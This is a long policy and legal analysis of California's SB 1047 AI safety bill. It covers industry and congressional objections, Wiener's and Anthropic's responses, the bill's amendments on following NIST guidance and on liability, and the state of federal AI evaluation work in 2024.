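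SIIA and CTA set out the scientific objection most fully in their letter to Newsom on 30 August. They said the bill assumed that developers could make their models safe if threatened with liability, but that the standards needed to measure the risks of misuse and error did not exist. They concluded that the bill demanded the impossible, because developers would have to foresee and prevent every misuse. By then, however, the bill required only reasonable care against critical harms.

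### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz

Meta had raised the problem of missing standards in June, in a letter from Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman told Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill contemplated, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This argument is close to Lofgren's, but Meta did not say that the benchmarks had to come from the federal government. Meta also objected to the burden on companies that release models openly.

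Google opposed the bill on other grounds. In the passage of its letter that The Markup quoted, the company warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, but one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. That preference was about who should regulate, so better tests would not have changed it.

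Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic, which was seeking amendments to the bill, all belonged to TechNet. TechNet signed the May letter asking California to let NIST finish its work. The largest developers could therefore leave the argument about timing to a trade association.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, did not mention NIST or the AI Safety Institute. His only point about standards was that auditors and the companies they audit would struggle without standardized metrics and benchmarks for AI safety. Most of the rest concerns start-ups, criminal penalties for perjury (which the August amendments removed), vague definitions, the shutdown requirement and open-source models.

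Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law that burdens this commerce far more than it benefits the state. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the burdens of SB 1047 would be tremendous and its local benefits almost nil, partly because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those crimes apply to the person who does the harm, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions beforehand.

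The doctrine can apply even when Congress has passed no law, so in making this argument the firm was not asking California to wait for a federal agency or law. One of its main authorities was a 2023 Supreme Court case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which most of the justices accepted that courts could weigh burdens and benefits in this way. But the pork producers lost, and California kept its law.

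### Which objections a NIST standard would have answered

If NIST had published reliable tests for every critical harm in August 2024, Meta's complaint about benchmarks would no longer have applied, nor would most of SIIA's and CTA's complaints about measurement. Auditors would have had the metrics that Andreessen Horowitz said were missing. The May coalition would have had to consider the safety protocols it had promised to discuss.

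The new tests would not have resolved OpenAI's objections, because Kwon argued that weapons risks were a federal responsibility and that rules should be uniform. They also would not have addressed Microsoft's preference for a national law, Google's concern about the business climate or the constitutional argument.

If NIST had never produced such tests, the scientific objections would have applied indefinitely, to legislation in Congress as much as in California. OpenAI's claim about federal expertise would have weakened, since the agencies would have failed at the task for which it recommended them. Its claims about federal authority would not have been affected, but unless Congress acted, no government would have been setting binding safety rules for frontier models.

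The argument for waiting for the Institute depended on its program lasting. Lovely criticized TechNet and other associations for ignoring the Republicans' promise to reverse Biden's executive order, the source of the forthcoming standards. CalChamber addressed the risk in its September letter, urging Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" hurry the state, because California could still legislate the next year. That was a fair reply, but if the new president stopped the work, the state would have to act without the federal standards.

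### What the companies gained from waiting

Voluntary federal work suited the developers because they could refuse it without penalty, whereas SB 1047 would have required annual audits and incident reports and exposed them to lawsuits. Lovely observed that the companies warned of catastrophe while claiming it was too soon to regulate, and that their caution did not extend to building more powerful systems.

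A company's claim can be both self-interested and true. Meta had an interest in there being no benchmarks, but Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the Institute, also said that December that the science of safeguards was unsettled. Anyone can check whether a standard exists, so the companies' interests matter more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how much compliance would cost or whether developers would leave the state. There was reason to doubt that developers would leave, because the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they had their offices.

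Opponents who said they favored regulation could also have named a binding rule they would accept. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would have supported a federal bill with the same duties as SB 1047. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, publicly asked Kwon to list the rules OpenAI wanted the law to impose on it and its competitors. Kwon's letter had listed none. CalChamber came closer by offering to support a California bill based on the Institute's work, but it did not say which duties the bill could contain.

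## The case against waiting: the bill's author, its sponsors and Anthropic

Scott Wiener agreed with OpenAI that Congress would ideally regulate frontier AI, but he thought California should act in the meantime. He and the bill's sponsors also argued that the unsettled science of testing was no reason to delay. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, thought the science was too unsettled for the state to tell developers how to prevent a catastrophe. It still wanted a law, and proposed one that could work without agreed tests.

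### Congress's record

Wiener answered Lofgren's first letter four days after she sent it. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". It had not acted on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality, and California had stepped in on all three.

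Wiener's remark about floppy disks was exaggerated, since Lofgren had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. But he meant laws that put safety duties on AI companies, and that act only organized federal research. His examples were also awkward for Lofgren, Eshoo and Pelosi, who had sided with California on privacy or net neutrality.

Ten days later he used the privacy example against OpenAI. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports him saying that, by the company's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law and its residents would have had no protection for their data. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that he also said OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", and that making companies test their products thoroughly would strengthen national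 security. The remark about provisions did not address Kwon's main argument, which was about who should regulate rather than what the bill contained.

Congress's past inaction is evidence of what it will do next, but does not settle who ought to decide. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, addressing that question more directly, told the House Democrats that if they thought a state law inappropriate, they should write a federal one aimed at the same risks, because Congress could override California whenever it chose. Passing SB 1047 would therefore have left the decision with Congress. It might have made that decision harder, since state laws acquire defenders, but it might also have given companies that disliked the law a reason to press Congress for a national rule.

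Four professors had written to California's leaders in support of the bill on 7 August, the same day as Lofgren's first letter. They were the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, agreed that in a perfect world the rules would be federal, but gave two reasons for not relying on that. Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had recently ended "Chevron deference", under which courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling made it harder for an agency to defend its rules in court if it stretched an old law to cover AI. This hardly affects NIST, which makes no rules for AI developers, but it weakens the suggestion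 that federal agencies could manage the risks with the powers they already had.

Wiener had doubted from the start that federal policy would last. In the February press release announcing the bill, his office described Congress as "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's executive order as in doubt. In the same release, John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI center, said the bill picked up where the executive order left off.

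The office planned to write the NIST consortium's best practices into state law, but the consortium was only just starting, so those practices did not exist yet.

### Promises the developers had already made

Lofgren complained that adequate evaluations did not exist. Wiener replied that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, in commitments to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* also reported voluntary agreements on testing between the major companies and government leaders in several countries. Wiener treated the White House promises as evidence that the companies could do what his bill required, while OpenAI had listed them as evidence that the federal government was dealing with the risks.

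They are good evidence that a developer can run some tests and act on the results, but weaker evidence that an outsider could tell whether the tests were good enough, which a court would have to do. A company can safely promise to test by methods it chooses, since it won't be fined if they turn out to be poor. Under SB 1047, poor testing that led to a disaster could have made it liable for both penalties and damages.

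Wiener answered that the law would improve with the science. Developers would have to consider NIST guidance and industry best practice as these changed, so the legislature would not have to amend the law every time a better test appeared. He also argued that the bill suited a young technology because it required less than the alternatives. It did not make developers get a government license, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. Bengio and colleagues called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk and did not hold them strictly liable, meaning responsible for a catastrophe even if they had been careful.

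Wiener thought a state that waited until standards were "completely clear" would never legislate. Gandhi likewise rejected waiting for "perfect information". Both overstated what their opponents wanted, which was standardized evaluations or finished work from NIST. But none of those opponents had said how legislators would know the science was ready, and without such a test, anyone who wanted to prolong the wait could do so.

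Lofgren had also suggested that the bill was moving quickly. Wiener answered that he had published an outline in September 2023, and that the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote. Lofgren had also called the dangers hypothetical. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons-related capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to soon be able to create novel pathogens.

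Gandhi argued for acting early and pointed to social media, where young activists had warned of harms for years before lawmakers responded. In its analysis of a later bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a more general warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce. Acting too early is the easier mistake to correct. A legislature can repeal a clumsy law, even if it can't recover the research or open models that the law discouraged, whereas nobody can reverse mass casualties.

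### Anthropic's proposal of 23 July

Anthropic sent its first letter on the bill before Lofgren or OpenAI had written. At that point, SB 1047 would have created the Frontier Model Division and let the state sue for large penalties even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed.

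Anthropic's view of the science was close to Lofgren's, and it had evidence from its own work. Less than a year earlier, it had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, but they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency that had never built such a model was unlikely to do better, and its mistakes would have bound every developer. Critics of the proposed Division also doubted its expertise, according to Maginative's *California's AI regulation bill heads to Assembly vote after major amendments* (2024).

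Lofgren had concluded that California should study the matter further, whereas Anthropic concluded that it should pass a different kind of law. Under its proposal, any company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a shortcoming in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

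Anthropic called this deterrence. A company that expected to pay for a disaster it could have prevented would have a reason to find out which precautions worked, and it would know its own models better than any agency could. The state would not need a finished standard from NIST, because no official would have to decide beforehand which tests were sufficient.

The least familiar part of the proposal was holding developers liable for other people's crimes. In June the start-up incubator Y Combinator had argued that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools". Anthropic accepted that a court would be right not to blame the maker of a laptop on which a terrorist had planned an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. But Anthropic argued that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable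 steps against it. Better evaluations would help a court decide whether those steps were reasonable, but they would not settle the disagreement about who is responsible.

A serious weakness of the proposal was that the public would have borne much of the risk when a company chose not to guard against the danger. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that people who honestly doubted the danger could make that choice, "at their own peril". A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages adds the least deterrence against the largest disasters, which most worried the bill's supporters. A rule that applies before release can stop a company that doesn't believe in the risk, but only if the rule requires the right things, and in 2024 nobody could promise that it would.

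### Which changes the legislature made

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, attributed the August amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows each version of the bill marked up against the one before, so readers can check the changes people requested against the result.

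| Anthropic's request | Made? | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes | The Government Operations Agency took over some of its functions |
| Have courts consider the quality of a company's protocol in judging reasonable care | Yes | One of four listed factors |
| Remove the criminal penalties for perjury | Yes | An ordinary signed statement replaced the sworn certificate |
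| Drop the rules on uniform public pricing | Yes | The whole section went |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with a new regulator | Yes | The Attorney General also receives the redacted copy |
| Ask for less precision in test plans | Partly | Developers no longer had to make tests repeatable before training, but had to keep repeatable records before release where reasonably possible |
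| Replace orders to delete a model with orders to secure it | Partly | The reference to deletion went, but courts could still order any relief they thought appropriate |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly | $10 million |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly | Limits on fines, none on injunctions |
| Remove customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No | Kept |
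| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No | 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No | Kept |
| Confine whistleblower protection to matters concerning the protocol | No | Employees could also report dangerous models |

The change to enforcement was less favorable to developers than it looked. The July text would have let the state seek a fine for any violation, but a court could have ordered a company to modify or shut down a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text limited fines for most violations by developers to cases of harm or imminent threat, and removed the limit on court orders. Silicon Republic reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was true of suits for most fines, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop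 the release of a model that had hurt no one.

### Anthropic's letter of 21 August

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the day OpenAI declared its opposition. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own version. It judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but said it was not certain, and it did not formally ask the governor to sign.

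Amodei saw the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early, but also as a reason to make companies invest in safety research, when they might otherwise spend only on making their models more powerful. SB 1047 would have encouraged that investment by letting courts consider developers' safety protocols. It would also have required every covered developer to have a protocol and to be honest about it. Some companies still had none, and nothing prevented the others from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results.

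Amodei still worried that the audits might bring back prescriptive rules. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would have to check compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. An auditor might then decide, before any accident, what reasonable care required. Anthropic did not expect the bill to work that way but found the language ambiguous. Fortune (2024) also reported Anthropic's concern that the reporting requirements were too broad.

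In its letter, Anthropic offered rough forecasts that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be well enough established for prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, in as little as two to three. If both forecasts were right, a state that waited for the standards would have used up most or all of its time to prepare. The forecasts were guesses by a company with an interest in the outcome, but the bill's critics had not offered dates of their own.

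Amodei conceded that national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought the AI Safety Institute would probably publish non-binding guidance on these risks, based on its work with companies such as Anthropic, and that California could use it in its own regulations without waiting for federal law. This plan answers much of OpenAI's complaint about duplicated expertise. But the plan would have worked only if the Institute survived and published guidance specific enough to apply, and if the important parts were not secret.

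Anthropic said its scaling policy was the first in the industry, so a law that let developers write their own protocols, and then compared them, would have rewarded work it had already done. But the law would also have exposed Anthropic to the same lawsuits as its rivals, which makes its qualified approval more credible than praise from a company the bill didn't cover.

### What a court would have compared

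Neither the sponsors nor Anthropic could point to an agreed test, so both relied on judges to decide whether a developer had been careful enough. Judges do this routinely. The standard also did not oblige developers to prevent every harm, as Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047*. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that existing law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and that people who don't may have to pay for the foreseeable harm they cause. Even without SB 1047, then, a developer whose model contributed to a disaster could have been sued for negligence, and the judge would have had no agreed test either.

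Under the bill, that judge could also have assessed the company's protocol, compared it with its rivals' protocols, and considered how rigorously the company had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks. The bill's final text called all these considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

Suppose a group used a covered model to help make a pathogen that killed many people. The court would first ask what the model had contributed. The developer would not be responsible if the group had relied on information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, and the sponsors expected judges to ask whether the group could have succeeded without the model. The court would then examine the developer's conduct. It could ask whether the company had run the biological tests described in its protocol, how it had responded to any worrying result, and whether rivals with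 similar models had taken precautions that it had not. A judge would not need a national benchmark to see that a company had skipped its own tests or ignored an alarming result.

A harder case is a company that released a model after running the same tests as its rivals and getting reassuring results that turned out to be wrong. Having matched its rivals would count in its favor, but a court could still find the whole industry careless, since customary practice does not bind judges. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for losses in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although tug companies did not generally supply them. But radios were available and would have helped. If nobody has a reliable test for a dangerous capability, a judge can't easily fault a developer for not using one. The duty of reasonable care would therefore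 have been much more effective against negligence than against ignorance shared by the whole industry.

The comparison also depended on there being enough companies to compare. In its July letter, Anthropic named four developers with such safety frameworks (itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic), and sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish one. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to publish a protocol. These protocols would have provided part of the benchmark that critics said was missing, though it would have been only as demanding as the companies chose to make it.

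An injunction before release would have been much harder to judge than a case brought after a disaster, when a court knows what went wrong and can work backwards to the precautions that might have prevented it. The court would have had to decide from disputed tests, with expert witnesses on both sides, whether the risk was "unreasonable". Lofgren's point about evaluations is strongest against the final bill here, and the August amendments had made such a case easier to bring. The Attorney General could have avoided the problem by seeking orders only over breaches that anyone could verify, such as an unpublished protocol, but the bill did not require this.

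### Locked-in practices and unpredictable liability

Anthropic had warned in July that rules written too early risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. The amendments removed the main source of that risk, prescriptive standards from a new agency, but the comparison between developers could still have had a milder version of the same effect. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to copy its rivals' protocols, even if an unusual approach would have been safer, because a court would find it hard to condemn what everyone did. But the bill also encouraged companies to improve their protocols. They had to review them every year, taking industry best practices into account, and a court could give a company credit for a protocol that was better than its rivals'.

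A finished federal standard would also risk locking in bad practices, and the risk may be greater, since a company that follows an official test has little reason to look for a better one. This risk is therefore a reason to keep any law flexible, whether Congress or California writes it and whenever it passes.

Unpredictable liability is the better argument for waiting. More than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", as The Markup reported, though few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training a model. Companies that could afford it would have had to guess what a court might consider reasonable several years later, after a disaster. In an online discussion of the *Guide to SB 1047*, one participant feared that judges could stretch the phrase "other grave harms" to suit the politics of the moment, while another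 was confident that they would follow the text. The phrase covered only harms comparable in severity to the others the bill listed, which would have limited how far a judge could stretch it. Anthropic had still thought it vague enough to ask for its removal.

A recognized standard could reduce this uncertainty if the law said that meeting it was enough. Under SB 1047, even perfect adherence to NIST's guidance would have been only evidence of reasonable care. State Senator Jerry McNerney later proposed supplying the missing benchmark through SB 813, the Voluntary AI Standards Act. Panels of AI experts, academics and government officials would write safety standards and certify developers, according to McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, which announced that the state Senate had approved the bill by 31 votes to 7.

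Developers would still have faced uncertainty while waiting for such a standard. Ordinary negligence law, which also requires "reasonable" care, would have continued to apply to them. Without SB 1047, a court hearing a negligence case would have had no list of factors to guide it, and perhaps no published protocol to hold the company to.

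## Did SB 1047 make developers follow federal guidance that did not exist?

For several months in 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to follow NIST's guidance. On 20 June the Assembly replaced that duty with a much weaker one, to consider the guidance. Almost seven weeks later, Lofgren objected in a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats, that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance issued by industry" and NIST, and that this guidance did not yet exist. By then the bill no longer contained that requirement.

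The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, joined the opposition two days after Lofgren's letter and gave the same reason in nearly the same words. According to Gandhi, the eight House members repeated it on 15 August.

### The duty to implement "all covered guidance"

In the 16 April text of SB 1047, "covered guidance" included guidance from NIST, or from the Frontier Model Division that the bill would have created, on the safety risks of potentially hazardous models. It also covered industry best practice on the same subject, including the testing procedures of companies with comparable models. The 16 April amendments had narrowed the definition by removing standards set by standards organizations and practices generally recognized by academic and nonprofit experts.

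Before training a covered model, a developer had to "implement all covered guidance", and its safety and security protocol had to describe in detail how it would do so. A developer could get a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties by determining that a planned model would not have or come close to having a hazardous capability. It had to incorporate all applicable covered guidance in making that determination.

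NIST's findings also affected the exemption directly. A developer could not rely on the exemption if it had reached the wrong conclusion by overlooking a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if NIST, the Division or another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. A developer could therefore have lost its exemption because of a NIST report criticizing a popular test.

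This wording was a problem because NIST writes its guidance as advice that companies can adapt. Under the April text, each recommendation would have become mandatory as soon as NIST published it, without a vote by the California legislature. The text was also inconsistent, because another provision in the same section treated the same documents as advice. It required developers to take other reasonably necessary measures "in light of" guidance from NIST and others.

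The lack of federal guidance was a smaller problem than the bill's reference to industry best practice. A duty to implement all of NIST's relevant guidance requires nothing of a developer until NIST publishes some. Industry best practices have no single author or publication date, so a company could not be sure which of its competitors' procedures counted, yet it had to implement all that did.

### From "implement" to "consider"

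The 16 May version of the bill included the duty to implement NIST's guidance, and the state Senate passed the bill with that duty in it on 21 May. The next version, dated 5 June, kept the duty in the same wording.

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the duty to implement covered guidance. The marked-up bill attached to its analysis for an 18 June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also struck out the definition of covered guidance, the exemption and the rule about foreseeable risks. It added a sentence saying that a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organizations. LegiScan dates the next version to 20 June, and the 3 July text still contained the sentence.

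| Version | Verb | Whose guidance | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April to 5 June | "implement", and "incorporate" for the exemption | NIST, the Frontier Model Division, industry best practice | Failing to follow the guidance broke the law |
| 20 June and 3 July | "consider" | The Division, NIST, other reputable standard-setters | Developers had to take the guidance into account but could depart from it |
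| Final text, duties of companies | "consider" | The AI Safety Institute, NIST, other reputable standard-setters, industry best practice; for developers, also the Government Operations Agency | The same |
| Final text, duties of the state agency | "be consistent with" | The Institute and NIST | California's audit rules and safety guidance could not contradict federal guidance |

The committee found it confusing to make a company judge whether a model was harmless before training it, a problem CalChamber had called a "perpetual catch-22". In its analysis, the committee explained at length why it was abolishing the exemption, requiring audits and creating a board to supervise the Division. It did not mention replacing "implement" with "consider", except perhaps under the heading "Various language changes", so someone who followed the bill through committee summaries could easily have missed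 the change.

The 3 July text was the current one when Lofgren wrote and when the eight members wrote to Newsom, because the Assembly did not amend the bill again until 19 August. Lofgren told Wiener that she had "carefully reviewed" the proposals, but her description of guidance "issued by industry" and NIST matches the old definition of covered guidance. By July, the only duty on developers that mentioned industry best practices was to review their protocols every year. She or her staff may have worked from an earlier text or from someone's summary of one, though the letter does not show which.

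In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener disputed the claim that the standards did not exist, citing a NIST draft and the developers' own commitments. He did not make the simplest reply, which was that companies only had to consider the standards.

### NIST and the Institute in the final bill

The final text names NIST four times, each time alongside the AI Safety Institute, which the July version did not mention. Two of these references concern companies: developers had to consider guidance from both bodies, and operators of large computing clusters had to do the same when checking their customers.

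The other two concern the state. By January 2027, and every year after, the Government Operations Agency had to issue binding rules for audits, along with guidance on preventing critical harms. Both had to "at a minimum, be consistent with" whatever the Institute and NIST had issued. Federal guidance had its greatest legal force here. If NIST had published recommendations on how to audit an AI developer, California would have had to write rules consistent with them, and courts could have fined an auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke those rules. But the agency did not have to wait for NIST, and it could write its own rules on any subject that federal guidance did not cover.

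The bill's timetable did rely on standards that might not have existed. Annual audits were to begin in January 2026, as much as a year before the first state audit rules were due. Until then, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not define. Andreessen Horowitz had already warned that auditors would struggle without standardized measures of AI safety. That concern was better founded than the complaint about NIST guidance, because the audits were mandatory, while developers only had to consider the guidance.

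### Whether liability rested on the guidance

Lofgren also wrote that the bill "bases its liability provisions upon such hypothetical guidance". As an example, she cited the lack of standardized evaluations that could confirm with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm.

Under the July text, a developer broke the law if it failed to meet any requirement in the bill's main section. One requirement was to consider guidance, so from 2026 a court could have fined a company that never looked at NIST's work. But a company that read the guidance and chose another method would not have broken the law by doing so. Lofgren's claim was therefore wrong about the July text. It would have been partly right in April, when a company could have been liable simply for failing to implement something NIST recommended.

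Her example pointed to a more serious difficulty, which was that a company could not honestly write the protocol the bill required if no adequate tests existed. The July text required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results that would be sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the developer's model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature had already softened the standard on 5 June. Before then, a company seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June amendment changed this to reasonable assurance, which it defined as not requiring "full certainty or practical certainty". But even under the softer standard, a company that works hard may be unable to give reasonable assurance if the available tests are poor.

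The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. In the final text, the protocol had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Developers also had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards.

Suppose a company ran the best biological tests available and concluded that they could not show whether its model was safe. Its protocol would arguably have been unlawful under the July text, because the tests could not provide the required assurance, but it could have been lawful under the final text if the company had chosen and run the tests carefully. This change, made twelve days after Lofgren's letter, answered much of her objection.

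The amendments did not fully answer the objection. The final text still banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm, and it did not excuse a developer for having been careful. This was narrower than the July version, which applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" such a harm. Even so, a careful company misled by poor tests could have broken the ban. A court might have excused the company by judging the risk on what the company could have known at the time, but the bill did not settle this. The lack of reliable evaluations could therefore still have led to liability, whether or not NIST had issued any guidance.

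### Was following NIST a requirement?

Gandhi replied to the House members that the claim about NIST was "outright false", partly because the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance. He was right about both the July text and the final one, but he did not mention that the claim had been true of the bill until June.

Gandhi also argued that the guidance existed, because NIST had published detailed recommendations in July. Wiener had been more careful earlier in the month, when he told Lofgren that the document was a draft and that NIST had not yet issued final guidance. Lofgren had also overstated her case, since NIST had published its general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and she and Eshoo called it a major milestone in understanding AI risks in their letter to the Speaker.

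Suppose NIST had recommended that outside experts try to remove a model's safeguards before its release. Under the April text, a company that used its own staff instead would have broken the law, even if they had found more flaws than outsiders would have. The final text would have allowed the company to use its own staff as long as it had considered the recommendation.

The bill did not require a company to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. But the company's protocol had to describe in detail how it would meet its obligations, and an auditor would check each year whether it had met them. A sensible company would therefore have recorded who read the guidance and what they decided. A less conscientious one could have written only a few lines saying that it had considered NIST's advice, which would have been hard to challenge unless something went wrong.

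The state's own guidance would have had the same status as NIST's. Developers would have had to consider both, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the state's guidance was "not mandatory".

### Voluntary guidance in a negligence case

A voluntary recommendation can still count against a company in court. In negligence cases, American courts commonly accept published safety standards as evidence of what a careful person would have done, though not usually as conclusive proof. If a model had contributed to a disaster, the Attorney General could have shown the court a relevant NIST recommendation and asked why the developer had not followed it.

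The bill's four factors for judging reasonable care did not mention NIST or the Institute. But two of them were the quality of the company's protocol and how rigorously it had managed its risks, and a court could have assessed both against federal guidance. The duty to consider that guidance would have strengthened the case against a company that did not follow it, because the company could hardly have claimed to be unaware of it. The company's best defense would have been a record showing that it had used a method at least as good, or that NIST's advice did not suit its model.

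Gandhi's statement that developers were not required to follow the guidance was correct, but it left out the pressure on them to do so. Once NIST had published specific guidance, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a developer either to follow it or to record why it had not. Vague guidance would have created much less pressure, because it is hard to prove that a company departed from it.

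Some of this pressure would have existed without SB 1047, because an injured person could have cited NIST's guidance in an ordinary negligence suit. In either kind of case, a court would ordinarily judge a company's care by what it knew or should have known at the time, so it would be unlikely to fault a developer for not following guidance that NIST had not yet written.

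## How far federal work on AI evaluation had got by September 2024

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, NIST had finished its general guidance on AI risk, and the AI Safety Institute had published a first draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models. No federal agency had published a reliable test of whether a model could cause a critical harm. The Institute was less than eleven months old, and its plans depended on money that Congress had not provided and on the voluntary cooperation of companies.

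Federal work had gone much further in some respects than in others:

| Measure | State on 29 September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Published guidance | Fairly mature: general guidance final, guidance on catastrophic misuse in first draft |
| Validated tests | Immature: no published test for any critical harm |
| Staff and money | Weak: expert leaders, but a small team paid for out of NIST's other research |
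| Access to models | New: agreements with two companies, no published results |
| Legal force | Almost none: one reporting duty, under an order that a president could cancel |

### General guidance

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed in the National AI Initiative Act. The House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) described the framework as a tool for industry, academia and "government at all levels", which would include California.

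The framework has four functions. An organization governs its AI systems by deciding who is responsible for them and what rules those people follow. It maps the risks by working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. It measures the risks through testing and monitoring, and manages them by deciding which to deal with and how. The framework applies to both a bank's lending software and a chatbot. NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept, so a developer could follow the framework faithfully without learning which biological tests to run or what result should stop a release.

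In May 2024 Colorado, without waiting for Congress, enacted a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Under the law, following NIST's framework can form part of a company's defense. But the law dealt with discrimination, which regulators had been identifying and proving for decades, while nobody had comparable experience with catastrophic misuse.

On 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline in Biden's executive order, NIST issued a generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, as a companion to the framework. It covers systems that generate text, images and other content. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the profile lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers can take to manage them. The risks include false statements, hate speech, easier cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Wiener pointed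 out the weapons risk to Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, and noted that NIST recommended thorough testing and monitoring for weapons-related abilities as models advanced.

NIST's profile, which gave final federal advice on weapons risks, had been public for twelve days when Lofgren wrote on 7 August that the guidance the bill referred to did not yet exist. Wiener also understated what was available when he replied that NIST had no final guidance, since only the Institute's guidance on misuse was still a draft. The profile advised developers to run tests but did not provide them.

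NIST did release free testing software called Dioptra that day. It measures how much an attack degrades a model's performance, for example when someone corrupts the training data so that the model misreads stop signs. In April, the Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order* had also announced a new NIST measurement program, which started with telling AI-generated content from human work. Neither would have shown a developer whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

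### The draft on misuse

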